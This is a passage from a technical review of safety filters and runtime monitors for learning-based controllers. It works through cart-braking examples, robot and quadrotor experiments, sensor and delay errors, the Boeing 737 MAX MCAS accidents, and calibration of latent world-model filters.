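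They tested the idea with a wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. One task was to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall, and the other was to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. One filter used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and accepted the action if the robot could come to a stop.

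The simulating filter had no violations on either task over five training runs. The filter with the learned estimate had some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods, one of which ended the episode at a violation while the other used a cost budget. Both filtered learners ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and a higher final reward, probably because it kept the learner from wasting trials crashing into the wall.

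These results support the practical advice more than the theorem, since neither filter was perfect. Zhang and colleagues derived FAITH's result for a perfect filter from Oh and colleagues' theorem. The violation counts begin only when the learner starts on its task. By then, Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback for 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the 100,000 they used to compare the methods on the goal task.

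### Agents that come to depend on the monitor

The theorem requires the filter to stay in place after training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when it is removed. They trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They varied the type of monitor, what the agent recorded and the learning algorithm, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then ran every trained agent 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

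In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached its target. The table shows results on the two-dimensional task for PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data. In these runs, the monitor used a safe set computed in advance. A violation is a step on which the agent broke a limit.

| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Violations per run, monitor off |
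|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor or penalty | 59.6% | 47.4% | 132.1 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| Monitor, proposal recorded | 85.3% | 83.2% | 154.9 |
| Monitor, proposal recorded with penalty | 88.2% | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| Monitor, action carried out recorded | 0% | 0% | 18.1 |

The agent that recorded its proposals without a penalty docked almost as well with the monitor off, but it broke a limit on about two thirds of its steps. It had learned to reach the target while relying on the monitor to enforce the speed limit. Adding the penalty almost eliminated these violations.

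The dependence also showed in the docking rate with another monitor, which simulated its fallback instead of using a stored set. Without a penalty, agents docked in 92% of runs with the monitor and 34% without it. The penalty narrowed the gap to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, penalised agents docked about equally often with or without the monitor. Results also varied between random seeds, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent.

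The learner's dependence on the monitor doesn't contradict the theorem. In the state where the cart brakes whatever the learner proposes, a policy that proposes accelerating is optimal as long as the monitor stays. This dependence is harmless if the monitor is as permanent as the brakes, but it matters if engineers plan to remove the monitor or if the monitor can fail.

Recording the action carried out was the worst choice for PPO. In the docking task above, the monitor overrode agents trained this way on practically every step, and they never docked. On the pendulum, they scored 851 of a possible 1,000 points with the monitor. Without it, they scored 307, and the pendulum left its safe range after an average of 65 of 200 steps. With the other recording methods, PPO scored about 988 with or without the monitor.

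Hamilton and colleagues recommend the penalty whenever training itself has to be safe. When it doesn't, as in a simulator, they found that penalizing violations without using a monitor was consistently among the best options. They left Neural Simplex's retraining on simulated proposals for future work.

They also concluded that PPO benefits more from a monitor than SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, found the opposite. Their learner chooses both a control action and how long to hold it, and a monitor can override both. Each override subtracts 100 points from the reward, and the learner observes whether one has just happened. SAC ended with no overrides on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a planar quadrotor. PPO, which they tried on the pendulum, either fell back to the shortest holding time or kept triggering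 overrides. Haroon and colleagues suggest that stored data help a learner make use of rare, large penalties.

Neither comparison is conclusive. In Hamilton and colleagues' study, the docking rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, and SAC rarely docked under any setting.

### Switching back and forth

A learner that doesn't account for the monitor can also make the machine jerk. Suppose the cart starts 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and its learner always proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². With half-second checks, the monitor makes the cart brake for three steps, lets it accelerate for one, makes it brake for two, and lets it accelerate again. Oh and colleagues note that earlier work reported such chattering in controllers designed without regard to their filter. The Simplex rover's stricter condition for returning control prevents rapid switching, but the learner still proposes actions that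 lead toward states the monitor blocks.

If a learner trains with the filter and records the actions it proposes, it learns that proposing to accelerate near the wall leads to braking, and it can choose to coast instead. A policy trained without the filter has not learned this. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a policy can lose reward even when the filter changes each action as little as possible, because the smallest change now may not be the best one for the rest of the task.

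In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025), an agent learned the shortest path across a small grid, and the researchers then put obstacles in its way. The agent ran into them when it had no shield, while a shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop left it standing in front of them indefinitely.

### Choosing a better replacement

Jin and colleagues address this by choosing the replacement action according to the reward it is likely to lead to. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next few steps. If not, the shield copies the agent's value estimates for nearby states and updates the copy in simulation, correcting every unsafe move. The agent then takes the best action according to the copy, and the process can repeat at the next step. The original estimates don't change, so the agent can return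 to its old route if the obstacle disappears.

Whether this worked depended on how far the shield looked ahead. With a horizon of zero, the agent was still looping after 30 steps. With a horizon of one step, it found a way around the obstacles, and its paths were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible paths. Each step took about 1.2 seconds to compute, compared with 0.7 seconds for an agent retrained on the new grid.

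In a second test, a gate on the agent's usual route stayed closed until the third step. The shield that stopped the agent was optimal here because waiting was the best choice. The predictive shield's paths were 6% longer than optimal, and a retrained agent's were 35% longer. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been better than waiting.

Both grids had at most 49 cells, and the method's claim to optimality holds only if nothing moves. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half the grid. A shield that avoided all of them would leave the agent few safe routes.

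In *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2025) let the learner adjust the shield, a robot navigation controller that solves an optimisation problem. The learner tunes the controller's parameters as the situation changes, which combines the controller's caution with the learner's ability to look further ahead. In simulation, robots reached more goals than with classic shields and had fewer collisions than with methods that learn the safety constraint during training. The researchers also ran the method on a real robot. To guarantee safety strictly, engineers would have to verify the shield at every setting the learner can choose, instead of verifying a single controller.

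## When the dynamics or the disturbances are not as assumed

A permissive monitor lets the learner go right up to the edge of the recoverable set. This is safe only if the safety model is accurate about where that edge is. If the model is wrong, the machine can crash even when a verified fallback works as designed.

### No room at the edge

A learner that earns reward for speed does best by braking as late as the monitor allows. An optimistic learner has a second reason to approach that limit, because it usually has the least data there. A driver who habitually brakes 3 m early might never find out that the brakes have become weak, but the learner finds out the first time the monitor takes over at the last moment, because the fallback then needs all the braking that the safety model assumes.

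Suppose the monitor assumes a deceleration of b = 2 m/s² and hands over at 4.5 m/s with 5.06 m left, which is exactly the stopping distance. If the brakes really deliver only b′ = 1.6 m/s², the cart needs 6.33 m. It hits the wall at

v · √(1 − b′/b) = 4.5 × √0.2 ≈ 2 m/s

Because of the square root, small errors in the assumed braking strength have disproportionately large effects. If the brakes are only 1% weaker than assumed, the cart hits the wall at 10% of its speed at handover. The formula applies to every handover at the edge, whatever the speed, so even a slight weakening of the brakes invalidates the certificate along the whole edge.

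A margin of 1.27 m would have prevented this crash, but not one at a higher speed. At 8 m/s, the assumed and real stopping distances are 16 and 20 m, so the cart would need a margin of 4 m. To work at any speed, the margin has to be a quarter of the assumed stopping distance, which is equivalent to setting b to 1.6 m/s² in the monitor. This lowers the permitted speed at every distance by about 11% and removes the same share of the permitted combinations of position and speed. The learner loses nothing if the brakes really deliver 1.6 m/s², because those combinations were never safe, but if they deliver 2 m/s², it gives up safe combinations to guard against weaker brakes.

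### A car with the wrong grip

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured how large an error in one parameter a filter can tolerate. They trained a neural network to approximate the largest recoverable set of a simulated car with eight state variables. The network takes the grip between tyres and road as an input, so it covers a wide range of surfaces, but someone has to supply the value. Without the filter, the controller drove the car too fast for its tyres, and the car left the track in every trial.

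The table shows results on different surfaces for a filter built only for a grip of 0.92 and for the adjustable filter when given the true grip. Each percentage comes from 30 trials.

| True grip | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the track, filter built for 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Left the track, filter given the true grip | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

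The researchers then gave the adjustable filter wrong values for grip. Errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm. On a surface with a true grip of 0.92, an error of 0.20 made the car leave the track in 40% of trials when the value was too low and 43% when it was too high. An error of 0.30 raised this to about 90% in both directions.

Underestimating the car's grip was also dangerous, whereas assuming weak brakes is always safe for the cart. The filter's corrections then suited a more slippery road than the real one and could themselves take the car off the track. Overestimating grip was still worse on slippery surfaces. With a true grip of 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials when the filter assumed 0.92 and in 17% when it assumed 0.52.

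A simple remedy is to judge each state by the worst grip within 10% of the supplied value. On tracks not used in training, this reduced the average speed by 3% at a grip of 0.92 and by 8% at 0.6. It also assumes that engineers know the grip to within 10%. Sahin and colleagues centred the band on the true grip in these tests, so the results show how much the margin reduces speed but not how much error in the supplied grip it can tolerate.

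They also tried the adjustable filter on a full-size car while a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor. The surface had a grip of 0.92, and they set the filter's assumed grip to values from 0.80 to 1.00. The car stayed inside the corridor every time. In simulation, the first failures appeared at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the road.

### A push that the bound does not cover

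A disturbance is any influence on the machine that the model leaves out, such as wind or a slope. Worst-case designs assume that it never exceeds a known bound D and prepare for the most harmful disturbance within that bound. If a gust can push the cart towards the wall with up to D m/s², the brakes achieve only b − D, so the monitor requires

x ≥ v²/(2(b − D))

With b = 2 and D = 0.4, the cart again needs 6.33 m to stop from 4.5 m/s. A tube design reaches a similar answer by predicting a range of positions instead of a single path. Gusts could move the cart up to 0.2 m from its predicted position after 1 second of braking, and up to 1.25 m after 2.5 seconds. Reachability methods calculate the same worst case by treating the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game. Robust shields for interval models apply the same worst-case reasoning to probabilities known only within a range.

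The required distance grows without limit as D approaches b. It is 10 m for D = 1 and 101 m for D = 1.9, and at D = 2 the brakes can no longer stop the cart. No finite margin can therefore cover an unbounded disturbance.

Disturbances that are usually small can still be unbounded. Suppose the wind changes every half second and its push follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The push then exceeds a bound of 0.4 m/s² about once every 4.4 hours of driving, and a bound of 0.5 m/s² about once every 20 days. A gust above the bound may not cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies. Engineers can either assume a bound or promise safety only with some probability over a limited time.

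In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) showed what can happen when a bound fails. Their quadrotor learned to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. They calculated a value V for every altitude and vertical speed, defined as the smallest margin to the floor or ceiling that the quadrotor could guarantee under the worst disturbance. The learner controlled the quadrotor while V was above zero, and the fallback took over when it reached zero.

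This worked when the bound was right. In one flight, the learner started with all its weights at zero, so it let the quadrotor drop. The fallback caught the vehicle with full thrust, and after about a minute the learner could roughly follow its target path.

In a later flight with a lighter quadrotor, the researchers assumed a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s² and switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. The fan stood on the floor, so its effect was stronger near the ground. The quadrotor had to use some of its control effort to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include. It struck the ground repeatedly even though its fallback was working.

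Assumptions about other moving objects can fail in the same way. In a hardware test in *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. The researchers modelled the drone as keeping a constant heading and speed, but in the test it turned towards the robot at random. When it turned into the robot's path, a Hamilton-Jacobi filter failed to prevent a collision, while the paper's filter prevented one.

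Designing a filter for the worst-case disturbance helps when the assumed bound on the disturbance is right. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) simulated a vehicle under a persistent disturbance. The vehicle exceeded its rotation limit with a conventional barrier filter but stayed within it with a filter based on a robust ellipsoidal invariant set.

### Checking the model during flight

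To deal with the fan, Fisac and colleagues added a second condition that triggers the fallback. Their software continuously measures the disturbance and calculates the probability that the disturbance at the vehicle's present state lies within the assumed bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback takes over even if V is still well above zero.

Suppose the bound is a 95% interval around an earlier estimate. If new measurements shift the estimate by one standard deviation and its uncertainty stays the same, confidence in the bound falls from 95% to 83%. A shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. If the fallback takes over when confidence drops below 80%, a shift slightly larger than one standard deviation is enough to trigger it.

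With this check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch as it came down into the airflow, retreated, and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The retreat used values of V from the same faulty model, but a theorem shows why it can still work. If the bound is right at every state where V equals some number α ≥ 0, the fallback can keep the system among the states where V is at least α. The bound needs to hold for only one such α. Suppose only the last metre of floor before the wall is dusty. A cart that always keeps a margin of 1 m does all its braking on clean floor, so the dust doesn't affect its braking.

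Because the software can't determine which fence is sound, it would ideally calculate the probability that at least one is. Fisac and colleagues could do this efficiently for only about 25 sample points, so the flights used the simpler check of the present state. That check guarantees, with at least the stated confidence, only that the fallback will keep V from falling at that moment.

The published comparison shows only one flight with the check and one without. The fan also suited the method, because its effect increased gradually and so gave a warning. A cart with weak brakes may give no warning. If it never brakes harder than 1 m/s² in ordinary driving, brakes that can deliver only 1.6 m/s² will match every prediction. Small prediction errors in gentle driving therefore don't show that the model is right under hard braking. The check relies on the further assumption that a mismatch becomes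 measurable while there is still room to retreat. For the cart, this means testing the brakes hard, well away from the wall.

### A model that is confident after ten seconds

A learned model can also set the bound too low because it was fitted to too little data. In another of Fisac and colleagues' flights, the quadrotor began with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After 10 seconds, the software fitted a Gaussian process to the measured disturbances, took its 95% interval at each altitude and speed as the new bound, and calculated a new permitted region. The vehicle began using it about 2 seconds later.

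The new region was too large. A Gaussian process predicts the disturbance in unvisited states from an assumption about how quickly it changes between states, and the software had estimated that rate from the same few measurements. If the measurements happen to be similar, the estimated rate can be close to zero, which makes the model's intervals narrow even where it has no data. More measurements don't immediately correct this, because until the software re-estimates the rate, an unexpected value shifts the model's prediction but doesn't widen its interval.

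The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the limit of the new bound. The confidence check handed control to the fallback several times, which kept the vehicle away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the software calculated a third region, between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again.

The certified region was wrong here, but the vehicle did not crash, because the software didn't rely on the certificate alone. The same check would have been less useful if the vehicle had first met the unexpected disturbance a few centimetres above the floor.

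### Estimating the disturbance

A fixed bound restricts the cart as much on a calm day as in a strong gust. A disturbance estimator can loosen some of that restriction. It compares the cart's measured motion with the predicted motion and treats the difference as the current disturbance.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, combine an estimator with a simulated backup manoeuvre. They assume a bound δ on the disturbance and a second bound ν on how fast it changes. A simple estimator with gain k then has, after t seconds, an error of at most

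δ · e^(−kt) + (ν/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The first term is the initial ignorance, which fades. The second remains because the estimate always lags a little behind a changing disturbance.

The simulated machine was much like the cart. It could accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit, and its main controller always pushed it towards a boundary. The disturbance was at most 0.08. A standard backup barrier filter, which ignores disturbances, let the machine cross the boundary. An earlier version designed for the worst case kept it safe but slow, while the version with the estimator kept it safe and allowed higher speeds.

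In the run with a slowly changing disturbance, ν was 0.016. With a gain of 2, for example, the error bound would fall from 0.08 to about 0.008 within a few seconds. That bound applies to the current disturbance, but the backup manoeuvre takes place in the future. The bound for τ seconds ahead is larger by ντ, so 4.5 seconds ahead the disturbance is as uncertain as it would be without an estimate. An estimator therefore helps most when the backup manoeuvre works quickly.

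Suppose the cart's estimator measures the wind's push towards the wall as 0.10 ± 0.02 m/s², and this push can't change by more than 0.04 m/s² per second. In the worst case, the cart then needs 5.48 m to stop from 4.5 m/s, compared with 6.33 m under a fixed bound of 0.4 m/s² on the push.

The prediction error also accumulates along the manoeuvre. If e is the estimator's present error bound, van Wijk and colleagues prove that the predicted and real states differ after τ seconds by at most

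(ν/L² + e/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1) − ντ/L

L is an upper limit on how fast the dynamics under the fallback change between neighbouring states, and it equals 1 for a cart that brakes at a constant rate. With the figures above, the bound grows from 0.025 after 1 second to 1.2 after 4 seconds. This is conservative, since the cart's position could be off by only about 0.23 m by then. Van Wijk and colleagues note that engineers can often find tighter bounds for a particular machine.

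The fixed bound is still necessary with the estimator. The set where the manoeuvre ends must withstand any disturbance up to δ, because the machine may have to stay there indefinitely.

### Brakes that wear out

A model can be right at first and become wrong as the machine ages. Suppose a cart has tested its brakes 1,000 times at 2 m/s², and then wear reduces them to 1.6 m/s². After 100 more tests, the average over all 1,100 tests is still 1.96 m/s², and the added data make this estimate look more certain. At 4.5 m/s, the monitor requires 5.16 m of stopping distance, but the cart needs 6.33 m.

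Using only the latest 100 tests would give the right average, but with an interval about 3.3 times as wide. Fisac and colleagues suggest discounting old measurements gradually by treating time as another dimension in the Gaussian process, though they did not do this in their flights. Relying on recent data assumes that the machine changes slowly compared with the rate at which it collects data.

A disturbance estimator can also track a disturbance that changes slowly, provided that engineers know a limit on how fast it changes. In van Wijk and colleagues' experiment with a slowly changing disturbance, the system crossed the boundary under the standard filter but not under the version with the estimator. But the standard filter also failed under a constant disturbance, so the experiment doesn't show that the change caused the failure.

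Another option is a Simplex design whose fallback is an adaptive controller, one that adjusts its commands when the machine responds differently from the model. If the cart's fallback aims for 2 m/s² and measures 1.6, it can press the brakes harder. If this correction takes half a second, the cart stops in 5.47 m and needs a margin of 0.41 m instead of 1.27 m. But if the fallback is already braking as hard as it can, adaptation doesn't help and the cart needs the whole 1.27 m. The monitor also needs a bound on how far the machine can stray before the correction takes effect.

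### What recent guarantees leave out

Many theorems about backup filters leave out disturbances. Kim and colleagues, for example, compare their three filters under a model with no disturbance term. Newer guarantees cover more but still have exclusions. Van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator "implicitly assumes that the state is perfectly known". Sahin and colleagues call their learned set an "uncertified certificate" because the network only approximates the true recoverable set. They also exclude rollover and tyre wear, and their filter keeps the car's centre of gravity inside the track but not necessarily its wheels.

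Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, gives the most explicit list of what the proofs do not cover. They exclude errors in the control matrix and "measurement noise, sampled-data effects, or nonlinear remainders", unless engineers can express these as an additional bounded disturbance of the kind the method allows.

The control matrix describes how strongly each command affects the machine, so the cart's weak brakes are an error in that matrix. Engineers could describe the weakness as a push of up to 0.4 m/s² towards the wall, but only if they had anticipated it and included it in the bound. Sampled-data effects arise because a computer updates its commands at intervals, while the proof treats the updates as continuous. Nonlinear remainders are the terms engineers drop when they replace the equations of motion with straight-line approximations.

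Fikri's simulations show how much this last exclusion can matter. A two-wheeled robot had to balance while staying within 8 cm of its starting point and 0.25 radians of upright, under a temporary push of up to 12 N. A single motor torque had to keep it within both limits, and the torque that corrects position can worsen tilt. A filter that always allowed for the full 12 N found no acceptable torque, even at the start. Fikri's filter used an estimator and assumed that the push never changes faster than 65 N per second, which reduced the uncertainty at rest to about 0.54 N.

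With the linear model, the filter kept the robot within its limits for all 16 combinations of model errors. Fikri then repeated the test with the full nonlinear equations and the same settings. The filter succeeded in 8 cases, and in the other 8 it reached a point where no torque satisfied all its conditions. In the linear test, the range of acceptable torques was 0.007 N·m wide at its narrowest, about 0.6% of the motor's limit.

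## When the monitor senses wrongly, acts late or misses a hazard

The cart can hit the wall even if its brakes deliver exactly the 2 m/s² that the safety model assumes. Its monitor may measure the distance wrongly, trigger the brakes too late or check for the wrong danger.

### A false reading of the state

A monitor relies on an estimate of the state computed from sensor readings. Suppose the cart's distance estimate can be off by 0.3 m and its speed estimate by 0.2 m/s. If the estimates are 4.2 m and 4 m/s, the monitor calculates a margin of 0.2 m. But the cart may really be 3.9 m from the wall and moving at 4.2 m/s, in which case it needs 4.41 m to stop.

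*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) divides the remedies into set-based and point-based methods. Set-based methods require an action that is safe in every state the estimate allows. The cart then needs 4.41 + 0.3 = 4.71 m at an estimated 4 m/s. Point-based methods check only the estimated state and add a term for the error. The cart's margin changes by v/b metres for each m/s of speed error, so a fixed term that covers speeds up to 8 m/s must be 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.1 m, which raises the requirement at 4 m/s to 5.1 m. In a test on a four-legged robot, drift in the onboard estimate made a standard barrier filter steer the robot into an obstacle, while the paper's filter avoided it.

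In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined an error term with backup manoeuvres and tested the result on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. All these methods need a limit on the estimation error. For learned perception, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates the worst-case error to the density of the training data. An exploring learner tends to go where data are sparse, which is also where this limit is loosest.

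### A late decision

At 4 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s between sensing and braking uses up 0.8 m. If the monitor doesn't account for the delay and signals the brakes with 4 m left, the cart hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. The delay also adds to the time between checks. With checks every half second and an allowance for full throttle, the required distance rises from 7.19 m to 8.57 m.

Other moving objects add uncertainty because they keep moving while the computer works. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues built shields that allow for this in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023). Their shield receives each observation up to a fixed number of steps late, but it keeps track of the actions the agent has taken since. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every state that those earlier actions and any changes in the environment may have led to. In one of their models,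 a pedestrian can move 1 m in each half-second step, so after a three-step delay the pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 m of the last observed position.

The computer first solves the game for a one-step delay and discards the states from which the agent can no longer win, then moves on to a two-step delay. This works because an agent that can't win from a state under a short delay can't win from it under a longer one either. For two cars at a crossing, the calculation took 13 seconds for a one-step delay and 167 seconds for a three-step delay.

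In a driving simulator, the shields braked earlier as the delay grew and prevented every collision in the scenarios tested. In the pedestrian scenario, rounding in the model occasionally left the shield with no action it could certify, but no violation followed. The guarantee holds only if engineers know the longest possible delay.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A monitor can also intervene when there is no danger. A needless stop only delays the cart, but some overrides can cause an accident. One example is MCAS, part of the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Its purpose was to give the control column the feel that regulations require, so it was not strictly a safety filter. But it acted without a command from the pilots and could counteract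 their inputs.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, used only one on each flight. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control, according to the official Indonesian inquiry (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). All 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. A US Federal Aviation Administration review (FAA, 2020) concluded that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS in both accidents.

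Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, but later raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2° nose-down, so two activations without correction could push it to its stop. If the pilots used their electric trim switches, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later. Boeing's simulator tests of a false activation went only to 0.6° and did not include repeated activations.

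The safety assessment relied on the pilots to correct a false activation and assumed they would respond within three seconds. On Flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, but MCAS kept moving the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations, then landed safely.

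The pilots were a poor backup partly because the same sensor corrupted their instruments, setting off a continuous stall warning and making the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The manuals did not mention MCAS, and the alert meant to warn of disagreement between the sensors did not work on this aircraft. KNKT concluded that the design was not fail-safe.

### Sensors, authority and reaction time

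The redesigned software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. The error on Flight 610 was almost four times that limit. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, so this remedy depends on the aircraft being able to fly without MCAS. If a cart's distance sensor may be wrong, the cart should brake instead of switching its monitor off. A third sensor would allow a majority vote. Before the aircraft returned to service, Leeham News' *Pontifications* reported that Europe's regulator would probably require a synthetic third sensor.

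A second computer does not remove the need for a second sensor. In the new design, each flight-control computer also checks the other's stabiliser commands. The standby computer does this with the same input data as the active one, so it can catch a faulty chip but not a false sensor reading.

The redesign also limits what a false activation can do. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it must stop before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. These limits matter when the software detects an electrical failure in one sensor, because MCAS then keeps running on the other sensor with no second reading to check it against. Limiting a fallback's authority is harder when safety depends on its full strength, as with the cart's brakes.

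The FAA required that safety no longer depend on how fast the pilots react after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Its evidence included about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and more than 4,000 hours of testing by the company. Two days after the review, the FAA (2020) published a directive that made the new software and a sensor test mandatory.

### Hazards missing from the rule

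Even with perfect sensors and no delay, a monitor allows any danger that its rule leaves out. The artificial pancreas had this gap because its monitor guarded only against low blood sugar. If the cart's rule covers only the wall, the monitor will let the learner drive into a box. The learner may do so often if the fastest route goes through the box and the reward does not penalise the collision.

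Filters that use camera images usually learn to avoid a fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user add a hazard while the robot is running by supplying an image of it. The filter then avoids situations that its neural network represents as similar to the image. Someone still has to think of the hazard, and the network's representation has to preserve the features that make it dangerous.

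### When safe and unsafe scenes look the same

Many robots plan with a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. A safety filter can use the same latent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) showed that such filters can produce unsafe behaviour when the latent lacks information about the hazard.

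The filter can also become needlessly cautious. If a safe scene and an unsafe scene have the same latent, the filter must accept a given action in both or refuse it in both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much caution this forces on a filter. They take recorded actions, label each one safe or hazardous by its outcome, and group those with similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. If cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, then

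overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

The overlap is 50%, because cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter with one decision per cell can accept no recorded hazard only if it refuses at least the share of safe actions that fall in cells with a recorded hazard. It must refuse each of those cells entirely, including the safe actions. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum. If the designers tolerated one missed hazard in ten, the filter could accept cell B and refuse only 20% of safe actions.

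### A threshold from held-out failures

In practice, a filter gives each action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets that threshold using hazards that the designers kept out of training. With n held-out hazards and a tolerated miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, where

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

The filter then accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores. The filter accepts it only if it ranks among the lowest k, which has probability at most k/(n + 1). Formally, the hazards must be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order.

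Mootz and colleagues used 598 hazards and a δ of 2%, so k was 11. A δ of 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards, and a δ of 0.1% requires at least 999. The guarantee holds even for a badly trained filter, which typically meets it by rejecting a larger number of safe actions.

The limit applies to each hazard separately, so the total risk grows as a learner proposes more of them. The limit is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so a filter can meet it while often missing one kind.

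### Three ways to build the filter

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The ball's sensors measure its position and speed, but a block in its way shows up only in the camera images. In the first design, the filter uses the planner's latent unchanged. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the safety labels, and the planner and filter would share the resulting latent. The third adds a separate encoder network trained only on the safety labels. All three filters used a δ of 2%, and the fallback was to brake.

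| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Latent also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder cut collisions to 7%. The other two filters cut them to 4% and about 1%, because they often stopped the ball permanently.

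The filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they can distinguish actions within a cell and may miss 2% of hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of latent cells lowered it to 37% for the separate encoder but did not change that design's ranking. These results come from one maze and one world model.

The planner's latent contained almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter that used this latent never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. A filter that shares the planner's latent therefore cannot correct a plan that ignores the block. A separate encoder can capture information that the planner's encoder discards, but a dirty camera lens would still affect both.

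### A learner that changes its own data

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left the extension to a planner's actions for future work. The difference matters because, as the table shows, the filter on the planner's latent accepted only 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. If a learner came to prefer routes past the block, most of its hazards would be the kind this filter misses more often. An exploring learner also changes its policy repeatedly, and any reward it gets from hazards the filter accepts trains it to propose more of them.

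One remedy is to add a safety margin for each policy change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) starts from a calibrated safety distance and adds the largest increase in prediction error that the update could cause. If 0.5 m was enough under the old policy and the update can add at most 0.2 m of error, the robot keeps 0.7 m away. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to barrier filters. Both methods need a known limit on how strongly a policy change affects the error, and a large update can require a margin too wide to be useful.

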